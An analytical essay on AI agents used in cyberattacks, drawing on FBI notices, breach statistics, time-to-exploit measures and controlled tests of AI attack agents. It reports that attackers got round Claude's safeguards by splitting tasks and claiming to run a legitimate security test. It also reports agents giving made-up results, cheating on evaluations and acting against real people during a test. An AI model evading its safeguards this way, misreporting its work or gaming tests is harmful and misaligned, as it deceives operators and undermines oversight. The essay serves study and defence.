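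Defenders sometimes limited what intruders could do after getting in. The FBI reports that security software on the victim's computers blocked attempts to move from a captured machine to the servers that manage the network's accounts. The intruders had also made a list of which computers lacked that kind of protection.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated 5 December, extended the warning beyond ARTEX to other tools. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The FBI now calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift, with campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. The attackers' machines contained scripts to try common passwords on many accounts and check which logins work.

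The FBI writes that these attacks generally "rapidly chain together multiple low-level misconfigurations to gain administrative control". At the small company, for example, the invoice page might reveal the names of the staff. One of them has a weak password on an account with hardly any rights. That account can open a forgotten settings file that contains an administrator's password. A security scanner would rate each of these problems as minor, and an overworked technician would put them all at the bottom of the list, but together they give an attacker control of the network. A skilled human could follow the same chain, but would have to decide that the company was worth the hours of work.

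The technician may have known about the settings file for years and judged it harmless. Knowing about each flaw is therefore not enough if nobody sees what the flaws make possible together.

The FBI's December notice also lists signs that help investigators recognise an AI agent: faster decisions, quick changes to requests that have failed, and immediate use of newly discovered logins. ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in the records of the systems it contacts, though an attacker can change that. The simultaneous copying in Lugano is weaker evidence than any of these, because it shows no sign of a program adapting to what it found. Constantin (2026) points out in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the notice names no victims. It also doesn't give the number of intrusions, so outsiders can't check the FBI's claim of a broad shift, which is a judgement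 by people with access to the cases.

### South Korea and ConnectWise

The FBI's November alert highlights two campaigns. In one, criminals after money attacked financial institutions in South Korea and took personal data on about 67,000 people. The FBI does not say how they got in. It lists the entry routes from all ARTEX activity together, without linking any route to a victim. The Korean firms might have lost the data through a guessed password or an unnoticed flaw in their in-house software. The case shows that an attack with AI agents did real harm, but it is not evidence that the attackers used an old flaw.

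The second campaign involved the Cloud Backup service of ConnectWise, an American company whose software other firms use to manage IT systems. It was a supply chain attack, in which attackers compromise a supplier to reach its customers. According to Greig, Microsoft attributed the use of ARTEX in this campaign to actors backed by the Chinese state.

The reported size of this attack changed. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (a tenant is one customer's separate area in a shared cloud service). Stanton's article of 17 November also reports access. *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the alert published two days later by the Kansas news site JC Post, instead states that the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to those tenants. The FBI appears to have corrected its text in between.

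The correction greatly changes what the figure means. The first wording suggests that more than 2,250 organisations were exposed to intruders. The second refers only to attempted sign-ins, so anywhere from none to all of those organisations may have been broken into. Anyone who quotes the figure as a count of victims is relying on wording the FBI seems to have abandoned.

ConnectWise is harder to reconcile with Schütz's claim than a guessed password. The FBI's list of entry routes includes logins taken from outside vendors and the abuse of trusted connections between different organisations' clouds, and either would fit this case. A customer in that position might have installed every patch and had strong logins for its own staff, but still been vulnerable because it had given a supplier access. On a broad definition, that access is a flaw. The customer had agreed to it and could have limited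 what the supplier was able to do, but could not have fixed whatever was wrong at the supplier.

### Italy, and 600 firewalls

On 23 November, the day before the Swiss advisory, Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, reported campaigns in which AI agents had compromised a large number of systems within a few hours. It named four tools, including ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. The campaigns are further evidence that AI agents can attack quickly and at scale, but YAC News's summary of the Italian notice does not give the number of systems or the flaws involved. YAC News also notes that the Swiss agency drew no connection between these campaigns and its own cases.

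Amazon supplied that information for an earlier campaign. Its security team's February 2026 report, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, describes a Russian-speaking attacker or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. A firewall filters traffic between a network and the internet, and FortiGate models often serve as the VPN gateway too.

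The attacker got in through FortiGate management pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with common or reused passwords and no two-factor authentication. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a bug in the FortiGate software. Anyone could have known about these weaknesses, and the owners could have fixed them at any time. Like the break-in at the small company through a reused password, these 600 break-ins refute Schütz's claim only if "flaw" means only a software bug.

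Amazon judged the attacker's skill to be limited. Commercial language models did the work the attacker could not have done alone, writing the tools, planning the attacks and suggesting the next command. They worked less independently than ARTEX, as a person still carried much of the work from one step to the next. Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, later found CyberStrikeAI running on a server that had been in contact with the targeted firewalls.

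This case is unusually valuable because the attacker carelessly left working notes, including records of failures, where Amazon could read them. Once inside a network, the attacker tried published flaws in other products and mostly failed, because the owner had installed the patch or closed the connection, or the system never had the flaw. When a network proved difficult, the attacker moved on to an easier one. The same person, using the same AI tools, got into neglected systems but not well-kept ones. That supports Schütz's practical advice better than anything published about the Swiss cases, though the attacker was weak and used the models of early 2026.

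### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a stronger attacker. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. It got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and telling Claude that it was doing a legitimate test for a security company.

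Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work. People made a handful of decisions, such as whether to move from searching for flaws to exploiting them. Claude examined the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, and collected and tested passwords. The group relied mostly on freely available testing tools and wrote little malware of its own.

However, the use of familiar tools does not prove that the flaws were familiar too. Anthropic did not identify the flaws or say whether they had CVE numbers. Claude looked for openings in each target's own systems, so some flaws may have been like the one in the invoice page, an ordinary type of mistake in a place nobody had looked. The report is therefore good evidence that an agent can do most of the work of an intrusion, but it provides little evidence about whether the victims could have known about the flaws.

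Claude also gave its operators made-up results, including logins that did not work and public information presented as a secret discovery, so people had to check its output. A year later, in an interview in Corriere del Ticino's *Gli agenti IA?* (2026), Stefano Zanero, a professor of computer security at the Politecnico di Milano, compared AI agents to an attack by many drunk and mediocre hackers. The comparison suits this campaign well because an agent that is wrong most of the time can still succeed if trying again takes almost no effort and one working password out of fifty is enough.

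### Attacks that nobody reports

Each of these reports describes an attack that somebody noticed, recognised as the work of AI and chose to disclose. Failed attacks and successful ones that nobody detected are mostly missing.

Unreported failures can greatly inflate the apparent success rate of attacks. Suppose AI agents get into 2% of the organisations they attack, and half of those victims notice and report it. Out of 10,000 attacks, 200 succeed and the authorities hear of 100. If no organisation reports a failed attack, the apparent success rate is 100%. If the authorities hear of 1% of the 9,800 failures, they learn of 98 more attacks, and the apparent rate drops to about 51%. If they hear of 2.4%, it drops to about 30%.

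Those numbers are invented, but they reproduce the Swiss figures of 100% and 30% without any change in the attackers, the defences or the true success rate. The true rate in Switzerland might be 2% or 50%, and the counts don't help determine which.

Because some break-ins go undetected, incident reports give a distorted picture of which flaws attackers use. The staff in Lugano noticed the intrusion because it disrupted their forms. A more careful intruder would have copied the same files and left the system running. Careful intruders are also more likely to have an unknown flaw, or zero-day, and to use it sparingly, since each use risks revealing it. Someone trying common passwords on hundreds of firewalls has no such secret to protect. Reported cases therefore probably overstate the share of guessed passwords and old bugs relative to zero-days. Nobody can work out the size of this bias from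 the reports.

Investigators can unintentionally undercount both new flaws and the use of AI. If a break-in matches a published flaw, they can quickly identify how the attacker got in. A new flaw may leave traces they do not recognise, in which case they record the cause as unclear. If an intruder privately uses a language model to write an exploit and then runs it by hand, the break-in shows none of the FBI's signs of AI use, and investigators count it as an ordinary case.

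The organisations that publish these reports also see different activity. Anthropic can watch what people do with Claude, but not with DeepSeek. A national agency hears from organisations that have to report or want to. Anthropic and Amazon both sell AI and security services, which gives them a reason to present AI attacks as serious and themselves as vigilant. This affects which cases become public, but it is no reason to disbelieve the companies, and Amazon's account in particular makes the attacker look rather incompetent.

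Finally, a case report can't show whether an attack depended on an AI agent, because there is no comparison case without the agent. The Lugano intruders may have needed one to find the flaw in the form software, or a person with a free scanner might have found it the same week.

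## Statistics on break-ins: which flaws are used, and how soon

Large collections of incidents are better than single cases for judging how common each method of breaking in is. In the two best-known collections published in 2026, slightly under a third of break-ins began with an exploited software flaw. The rest began in many other ways, such as a stolen login or a deceived employee.

### Two collections of break-ins

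Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 data breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon, an American telecoms company that also sells security services, combines its own investigations with publicly reported cases and material from almost a hundred contributors, including insurers, police forces and security companies. It counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised is confirmed to have obtained data, so the report omits intrusions that defenders stopped before any data was obtained.

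Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on narrower data. Its figures come from more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant, which Google owns, spent investigating break-ins for clients in 2025.

| First step of the break-in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Using a stolen login | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing, a message that tricks the recipient | 16% | 6% (email only) |
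| Deceiving somebody in a live conversation | 6% | 11% (by phone) |

Both companies calculate the shares only from cases where they know the first step. Verizon also leaves out breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their access.

If "vulnerability" meant only a software bug, Schütz's claim would be wrong for many of these break-ins, because roughly two thirds of them did not begin with an exploit. The true proportion is probably somewhat lower, because in a tenth of Mandiant's cases the intruders took over access that another group had already gained, possibly through a software flaw.

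The figures of 31% and 32% are so close partly by coincidence. Mandiant counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number, so an attack on the small company's custom-built invoice page would fall into another category. The share of break-ins that began with an exploit also varies greatly between groups of victims, from 51% of those Mandiant investigated in Europe, the Middle East and Africa to 28% in the Americas. In break-ins to cloud services, exploits accounted for 6% and phone calls for 23%.

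Changes from year to year are even less certain. The share of breaches in Verizon's data that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31% in one year, but Verizon had also begun collecting more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which often use a single flaw against hundreds of victims. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 breaches, 2,000 of which began with an exploit, adding 1,600 victims of such campaigns would raise the exploit share from 20% to 31% even if attackers had not changed their behaviour. Some of the increase in Verizon's data may well be real.

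The fall in stolen logins, from 22% to 13%, is also partly due to a change in definition. Verizon made live deception a separate category this year, and without that change the share would have been 16%. Counting later steps as well as the first, Verizon found that intruders misused logins in 39% of breaches, more often than they exploited a flaw.

### Zero-days and flaws that already had a fix

The shares for exploited flaws combine zero-days, which the victim could not have patched, with flaws that already had a patch. Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate count of zero-days, which it defines as flaws that attackers used before a patch was publicly available. It counts 90 that came to light in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The figures draw on Google's own research and on public reports that Charrier and colleagues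 consider reliable.

These are counts of flaws, not victims. One zero-day might give a spy access to a few phones, and another might give criminals access to hundreds of companies. Attackers sometimes need three or more flaws in a row to take over one phone, and each counts separately. Just over half of the 90 were in products for individual users, such as phones, browsers and desktop operating systems. Fourteen were in devices at the edge of a network, the category that includes the small company's VPN gateway. Charrier and colleagues think this number is too low, because most such devices cannot run the security software that would reveal an attack.

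The totals also change as investigators discover older attacks. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), Google originally counted 75 zero-days for 2024 and 98 for 2023. The 2025 figure will probably rise a little too.

Many flaws start as zero-days and remain useful to attackers after the patch. This was true of the three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations, which were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards. Patching could have protected a company attacked that summer, but not one attacked before the release. All these attacks involve the same CVE number, so an analyst needs the date of each attack to tell which victims had a chance to patch.

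The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV). It covers both kinds of flaw and is meant to help organisations decide what to patch first. According to Verizon, it had 1,526 entries in February 2026, a tiny fraction of all flaws with a CVE number. Because KEV lists flaws and not break-ins, it doesn't show what share of break-ins involved stolen logins or phishing.

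Over a recent twelve-month period, Verizon and a research partner detected activity against 991 of the flaws in the catalogue. Nearly half of these were under attack almost constantly, on 96% of days on average. Of the constantly attacked flaws, 80% had received their CVE number before 2024, so organisations had had about two years' notice.

This is good evidence for Schütz's advice to remove known weaknesses, since attackers would be unlikely to keep trying old flaws if nobody still had them. It is also consistent with Mandiant's list of recent zero-days, because the detected activity presumably includes many failed automated attempts, whereas Mandiant investigates attacks serious enough for the victim to call in specialists.

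### Akira and the SonicWall devices

According to BACS's *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026), the Akira ransomware attacks on SonicWall devices in Switzerland used a flaw that had been public since August 2024 and for which a security update existed. The attackers were at first suspected of having a zero-day.

Many owners had not fully carried out SonicWall's instructions, so the attackers could use login details that still worked to gain access with extensive rights. This suggests that some victims had installed the update but had not replaced their old logins, although BACS does not say how many. If so, their devices would not have appeared on a list of missing patches. The categories in the table also overlap here, because an investigator could record such a break-in as either an exploited flaw or a stolen login.

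These attacks used a publicly known flaw that the owners had had about a year to deal with. The attacks therefore fit Schütz's argument better than almost any other recorded Swiss case, and they did not depend on AI discovering anything.

The number of Akira attacks known to BACS rose from 7 in the first half of 2025 to 26 in the second, but some of this increase may come from a change in counting. For the second half, BACS began to include ransomware cases from mandatory reports and from its national partners, and these made up 32 of the 79 cases it counted across all groups. The number of voluntary reports stayed roughly constant. BACS nevertheless concluded that Akira had become more active, and Mandiant encountered Akira more often than any other ransomware worldwide.

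### How to measure time to exploit

Time to exploit is the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its first known use in an attack. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch instead, which is often on the same day as disclosure. If a flaw becomes public on 1 March, attackers first use it on 4 March and the patch arrives on 10 March, the time to exploit is three days from disclosure but minus six days from the patch. A negative number means that the first known attack came before the starting date.

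On Mandiant's measure, the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, the latest year in the series. An invented example shows why this doesn't mean that patches now generally arrive a week too late.

The average time from patch to first attack can be −7 days, as Mandiant estimates, even if most of the flaws were patched before anyone attacked them. Suppose attackers used ten flaws in one year. They first used six of them 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 days after the patch, and the other four 5, 15, 40 and 88 days before it. The ten values add up to −70, so the average is −7 days. It is negative because attackers had been using a few zero-days for a long time before the patch.

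The result also changes greatly with small changes in what goes into it:

| Flaws in the average | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| All ten | −7 days |
| Only the six first used after the patch | 13 days |
| All except the one used 88 days before the patch | 2 days |
| All ten, plus one that attackers first use 200 days after the patch | 12 days |
| All ten, but the "40 days after" flaw turns out to have been in use 60 days before the patch | −17 days |

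The fourth row matters most for recent years. An analyst who calculates the 2025 average in early 2026 cannot yet include flaws from 2025 that attackers will first use in the summer of 2026, so the average will be too low until those cases are added. Even a complete average describes only the small minority of flaws that attackers use, because a flaw that is never exploited has no time to exploit.

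Late discoveries push the average in the opposite direction, as in the last row. Mandiant found that spies had typically been inside a network for about four months before anyone noticed them. If investigators then find that the spies came in through a zero-day, the date of its first known use may move back by months.

The Oracle flaw among Mandiant's top three is a real example. In late September 2025, criminals began emailing executives to say they had stolen data from their companies' Oracle systems. Investigators then worked backwards to find when the attacks began. Charrier and colleagues date the first exploitation to 9 August, weeks before a patch was available, but also mention suspicious activity on 10 July. Counting that activity as the first attack would lower this flaw's time to exploit by another 30 days. If the criminals had not sent the emails, the flaw might have entered the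 statistics much later.

The average also combines two trends, the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days and how quickly attackers use flaws that already have a patch. In the example, the zero-days average −37 days and the other flaws average 13 days. If the share of zero-days fell from four in ten to two in ten, with both averages unchanged, the overall figure would rise from −7 to 3 days. A falling average therefore does not by itself show that attackers are exploiting patched flaws faster, which is what matters for the advice to install patches sooner.

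Charrier and colleagues observed that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread use by several groups was shrinking, especially among groups linked to China. They suspect that these groups are developing exploits and sharing them with one another faster than before.

Even an accurate figure would describe only the first known attack anywhere in the world. The small company needs to know when somebody will attack its own gateway, which could be hours or a year later. Akira attacked its Swiss victims about a year after the flaw became public, and the time to exploit does not include that delay. For the same reason, patching is still useful when the average is negative. The six groups that exploited the SAP flaw after its patch was released could have used it only against unpatched systems.

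### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Most of the acceleration happened too early for AI agents to have caused it. Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had happened by 2024. The first reported espionage campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work took place in 2025. Earlier language models may have helped some attackers write exploits in 2023 and 2024, but Mandiant describes a continual decline since 2018, when no such models were available.

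Mandiant found that attackers were using AI more, especially to research targets, deceive people and write malware. But it did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and it attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

Verizon examined the question using Anthropic's data on 793 people or groups who had misused Claude for cyberattacks between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic sorted their requests by attack technique. Of the requests for help getting into a system, 44% were for phishing and 32% for exploiting flaws. If AI help made phishing much more successful, phishing's share of breaches should have grown, but it stayed at 16%. This suggests that AI help did not have that effect, but does not prove it, because better email filters may have cancelled out better phishing messages, or exploitation may have grown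 just as fast.

The same data support the second step of Schütz's argument, that AI mainly speeds up common attacks. Half of the requests concerned techniques with at least 55 known malicious programs or attack tools. Less than 2.5% concerned techniques with one known example or none. However, Anthropic sorted the requests into a standard list of known techniques, so a new technique had no category of its own. The data also cover only users whom Anthropic caught misusing its own models.

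According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to organisations falling behind with their patches than to AI. In 2025 the typical organisation had 16 different KEV flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before, and took longer to patch them, which helped attackers even if they were no faster than before.

Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), gave a different impression. It put the 31% under a heading about breaches "in an AI world", though Verizon acknowledged that the data were older than the latest AI models. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported Verizon's statement that AI was shortening the path to exploitation "from months to hours in some cases". That may be true, but it does not show how common those cases are or explain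 the change in the average.

Like Anthropic and Amazon, the companies behind these statistics have a commercial interest in how readers understand them. Verizon and Google sell security services, and customers who fear faster attacks are more likely to buy them. Tenable, which sells software for finding unpatched flaws, supplied data to Verizon and then published *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) under a headline about slower repairs and faster exploitation. This interest is more likely to affect which numbers are put in headlines, and how firmly press releases link them to AI, than the numbers themselves. Mandiant's statement that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025 is more credible because a more alarming answer would have been better for business.

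None of these collections covers the attacks of autumn 2026. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. Charrier and colleagues expected AI to speed up both the discovery of flaws and the development of exploits during 2026. Next year's figures could test that forecast. If attackers are using AI to find many new flaws, the number of zero-days should rise clearly above the 60 to 100 a year recorded since 2021. If they are mainly using it to exploit known flaws faster, the time from patch to first attack should shrink even when analysts exclude zero-days.

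## Controlled tests: AI agents against flaws that are already known

With controlled tests, researchers can study the newest models without waiting for next year's statistics. They set up a system, let an AI agent attack it, and repeat the attack with other models or instructions, which nobody can do with a real break-in.

### How researchers build a test

A test needs a target with a flaw, an agent with tools, a budget, and a way to check whether the agent got in. The target is often an old version of a real program with a published flaw. The agent works through a command line, a web browser and similar tools. The budget limits attempts, time, or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

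*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such targets built from web applications. One is a website with an add-on for online courses that failed to check whether people were allowed to use some of its functions. The agent gets the site's address and a list of eight goals, such as reading a secret table in the database, creating a certain file on the server or altering stored data, and succeeds if it achieves any one of them. To check whether stored data was altered, a grading program calculates a short number from the contents of the table of posts. The number changes if the table has been altered.

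Before testing any agent, the researchers exploited each flaw themselves to confirm that it could be done. Setting up and exploiting one flaw took them 5 to 24 hours of work. This step makes the test fair, but it also means that every target is known to have a flaw, so an agent's success cannot refute Schütz's claim that an agent needs a flaw to get in. The tests bear on the rest of his argument, because they measure how much an agent has to be told about a flaw and how quickly and cheaply it can exploit one.

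### With and without a description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 published flaws in open-source software, including WordPress add-ons and Python packages. They used 91 lines of code to connect GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a browser, a terminal, web search and a few other tools. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts when it had their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

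The 87% success rate depends on allowing five attempts, since single attempts succeeded only 40% of the time. With a 40% chance per attempt, an agent would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.6^5), which is close to the observed 87%. Attackers can usually try again too, so the 87% figure is more relevant than the 40%.

The average attempt cost $3.52, or $8.80 per successful exploit at a 40% success rate. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. Half an hour seems short compared with the 5 to 24 hours in CVE-Bench, even though those hours included setting up the software.

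The gap between 87% with the description and 7% without it matters for Schütz's argument because anyone can read the description in a CVE entry. An agent like this one was dangerous mainly after a flaw became public, so a company that installed patches promptly would have removed most of the flaws it could exploit. If agents do as well without a description, the small company's invoice page, which has no CVE number, is as exposed as a gateway missing a two-month-old patch.

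Without the description, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but could exploit only one of them, so the description probably helped it exploit flaws as well as find them. The agent could also search the web, so some of its successes may have come from published instructions.

CVE-Bench repeated the comparison on 40 harder web flaws, which became public in May and June 2024 and all had a severity of at least 9 out of 10. Zhu and colleagues call the version without a description "zero-day", although the flaws were public and only the agent lacked the information. The best early results, given five attempts, were 12.5% (five flaws) with the description and 10% (four flaws) without it, according to a list in *CyberEvolver* (2026). The gap had almost disappeared, but only because the agents of early 2025 could rarely exploit these flaws even with a description.

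In February 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks, far above both early results. The score probably overstates the model's skill somewhat, because it comes from the original version of the test. Other researchers had found faults in that version's grading, which later versions corrected. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported cheating in all of its own cyber capability tests.

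An agent may also succeed because its model's training data described the flaw, which is possible when a model released in 2026 is tested on flaws from 2024. Fang and colleagues could check for this because 11 of their 15 flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data. The agent exploited nine of those 11. Running the same check on a newer model requires newer flaws or unpublished ones.

Such evidence exists for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from autumn 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that in a test built around 20 serious known flaws, the model also found and used two zero-days. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published by the security company Irregular, reports that it found and exploited other zero-days in widely used software and phones. The strongest models therefore no longer depend on a published description of a flaw, though these results do not give a success rate to compare with the 7% from 2024.

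Both sets of targets leave out some common ways to break in. CVE-Bench forbids guessing passwords, which is how Amazon's attacker got into 600 firewalls. Both teams also used only open-source software, because they had to install the vulnerable versions themselves. Many VPN gateways and firewalls, the devices at the edge of a company's network, run closed software, so the results may not apply to them.

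### Against professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a real target instead. Ten professional testers and several AI agents, each with an ordinary student account, looked for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

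The university scanned for flaws every month, set deadlines for repairs according to severity, and required firewalls on individual machines. Even so, all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system. They exploited default or weak passwords, outdated server software, and a web page that passed a visitor's text to the database as a command. Together they found 49 different flaws. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the others were found by only one or two people.

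This is better evidence about Schütz's condition than any laboratory test, because nobody had planted the flaws. An organisation with an orderly repair programme was still far from "no vulnerability". The testers found few of the same flaws, which also fits Schneier's view that flaws are plentiful, although ten hours may have been too short for their findings to overlap more.

One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, nine of which were real. The ranking depends on a scoring system that the researchers designed to reward difficult and serious findings. By the number of real findings alone, that version would have come third.

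The study's summary compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version came seventh, behind five of the professionals, and only six of its 11 findings were real. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

ARTEMIS benefited from being able to follow several leads at once, with up to eight sub-agents working in parallel. One professional, by contrast, noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also got into an old server whose page the professionals' browsers refused to load because its encryption was outdated. ARTEMIS worked from the command line and could ignore the warning. But it handled graphical pages badly. On a remote-control page for Windows machines, it reported some minor faulty settings but missed a much more serious flaw that let an intruder run commands on a machine. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw. ARTEMIS also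 sometimes reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

Lin and colleagues then gave the cheaper version hints about four flaws it had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once. The team concluded that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it. GPT-4 had shown the same weakness the year before. The models in ARTEMIS date from 2025, and newer ones are much better.

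The test also ran without an active defence, because the IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious actions that they would otherwise have stopped. The result therefore shows how many flaws an agent could find in a real network, but not how far it would have got before somebody intervened.

### Simulated company networks

AISI tests agents on whole simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. An agent has to move from machine to machine, give up on dead ends, and apply what it learned in one place to another. In the range "The Last Ones", it must steal data from a protected database in a 32-step attack. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

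An AI agent's results depend heavily on its computing budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that multiplying the computing budget by a given factor added about the same amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off. A failure on a small budget may therefore reflect the budget more than the model's ability.

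In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

These two ranges do not test whether an agent can get in from outside, because the agent starts with access to the network. They resemble the small company after an attacker has got through its gateway. AISI also acknowledges that the ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

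Attackers may soon have similar abilities. On AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of its tests took action against real people in the summer of 2026, and it resumed most testing around the beginning of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. In November it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a much harder network, "Zero Energy".

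### Zero Energy, a network without a planted way in

Zero Energy bears more directly on Schütz's claim than the earlier ranges, because its designers tried to make it secure and planted no route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months on it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

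The company managed accounts separately for its office, management and research systems. It gave administrators a dedicated computer for sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and ran security software on its machines. The agent started with a network connection but no login. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which an intruder can often use in place of the password.

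GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The typical costs were higher, but still small for an attack on a company's research:

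| Test | Result | Time or effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on 15 published flaws, with description | 40% of single attempts | About 24 actions per attempt | $8.80 per success |
| ARTEMIS on the university network, second-placed version | 9 real flaws in the first 10 hours | 16 hours in all | $944 |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours (median) | $429 (median) |
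| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours (median) | $168 (median) |

Besides trying familiar attacks, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. It is some of the best evidence against relying on the second step of Schütz's argument, that AI mainly speeds up common attacks. That step describes what attackers were doing in late 2026, but the strongest models could already do more.

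Zero Energy does not refute the first step, because the network did have flaws. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that made the attack easier. The most important was a misconfigured router, which let the model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and so reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Microsoft's protection for stored logins was switched off because it did not work well on simulated computers. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, so the network was not fully patched.

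On the three questions, a flaw existed, the designers apparently did not know about it, and they could have corrected the router at any time. The FBI found the same kind of ordinary mistake behind many ARTEX intrusions. If specialists with five months and a single small network leave an opening by accident, a company with hundreds of services and two technicians is unlikely to do better. AISI reports a similar experience with its own systems. Over two weeks, its staff used AI models to search a copy of its research platform for faulty settings, and they found and fixed several real problems.

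The perfect score calls for some caution, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. More importantly, all 12 runs attacked the same network, and they might have gone differently if its router had been configured correctly. The runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy reliably, but not what share of well-kept networks it could break into.

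OpenAI's safeguards were also switched off, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same attack simply by asking for it. But many real companies would be easier to attack, because the test network was unusually small and tidy, with no real employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems.

The British NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that the progress of such models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That is fair when it comes to finding a way in. It is unclear whether the models would have completed the attack against active defenders, who would have had fifteen hours to notice it, because Zero Energy had automatic security software but no staff or AI system to respond to its alarms.

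### When somebody is defending

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put an AI defender into the network. In one exercise, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a network based on a technology company with about 20 machines, while AI defended it. The network had several flaws that a person could have exploited in an undefended copy: default passwords, passwords shared between services, and a setting that stored passwords in a recoverable form.

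Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when the defender closed connections and changed rules during the attack. In several military configurations, the defender stopped the attack completely. Alias Robotics makes the software that ran the agents, so it has an interest in the result, and the wide range suggests that much depended on the set-up.

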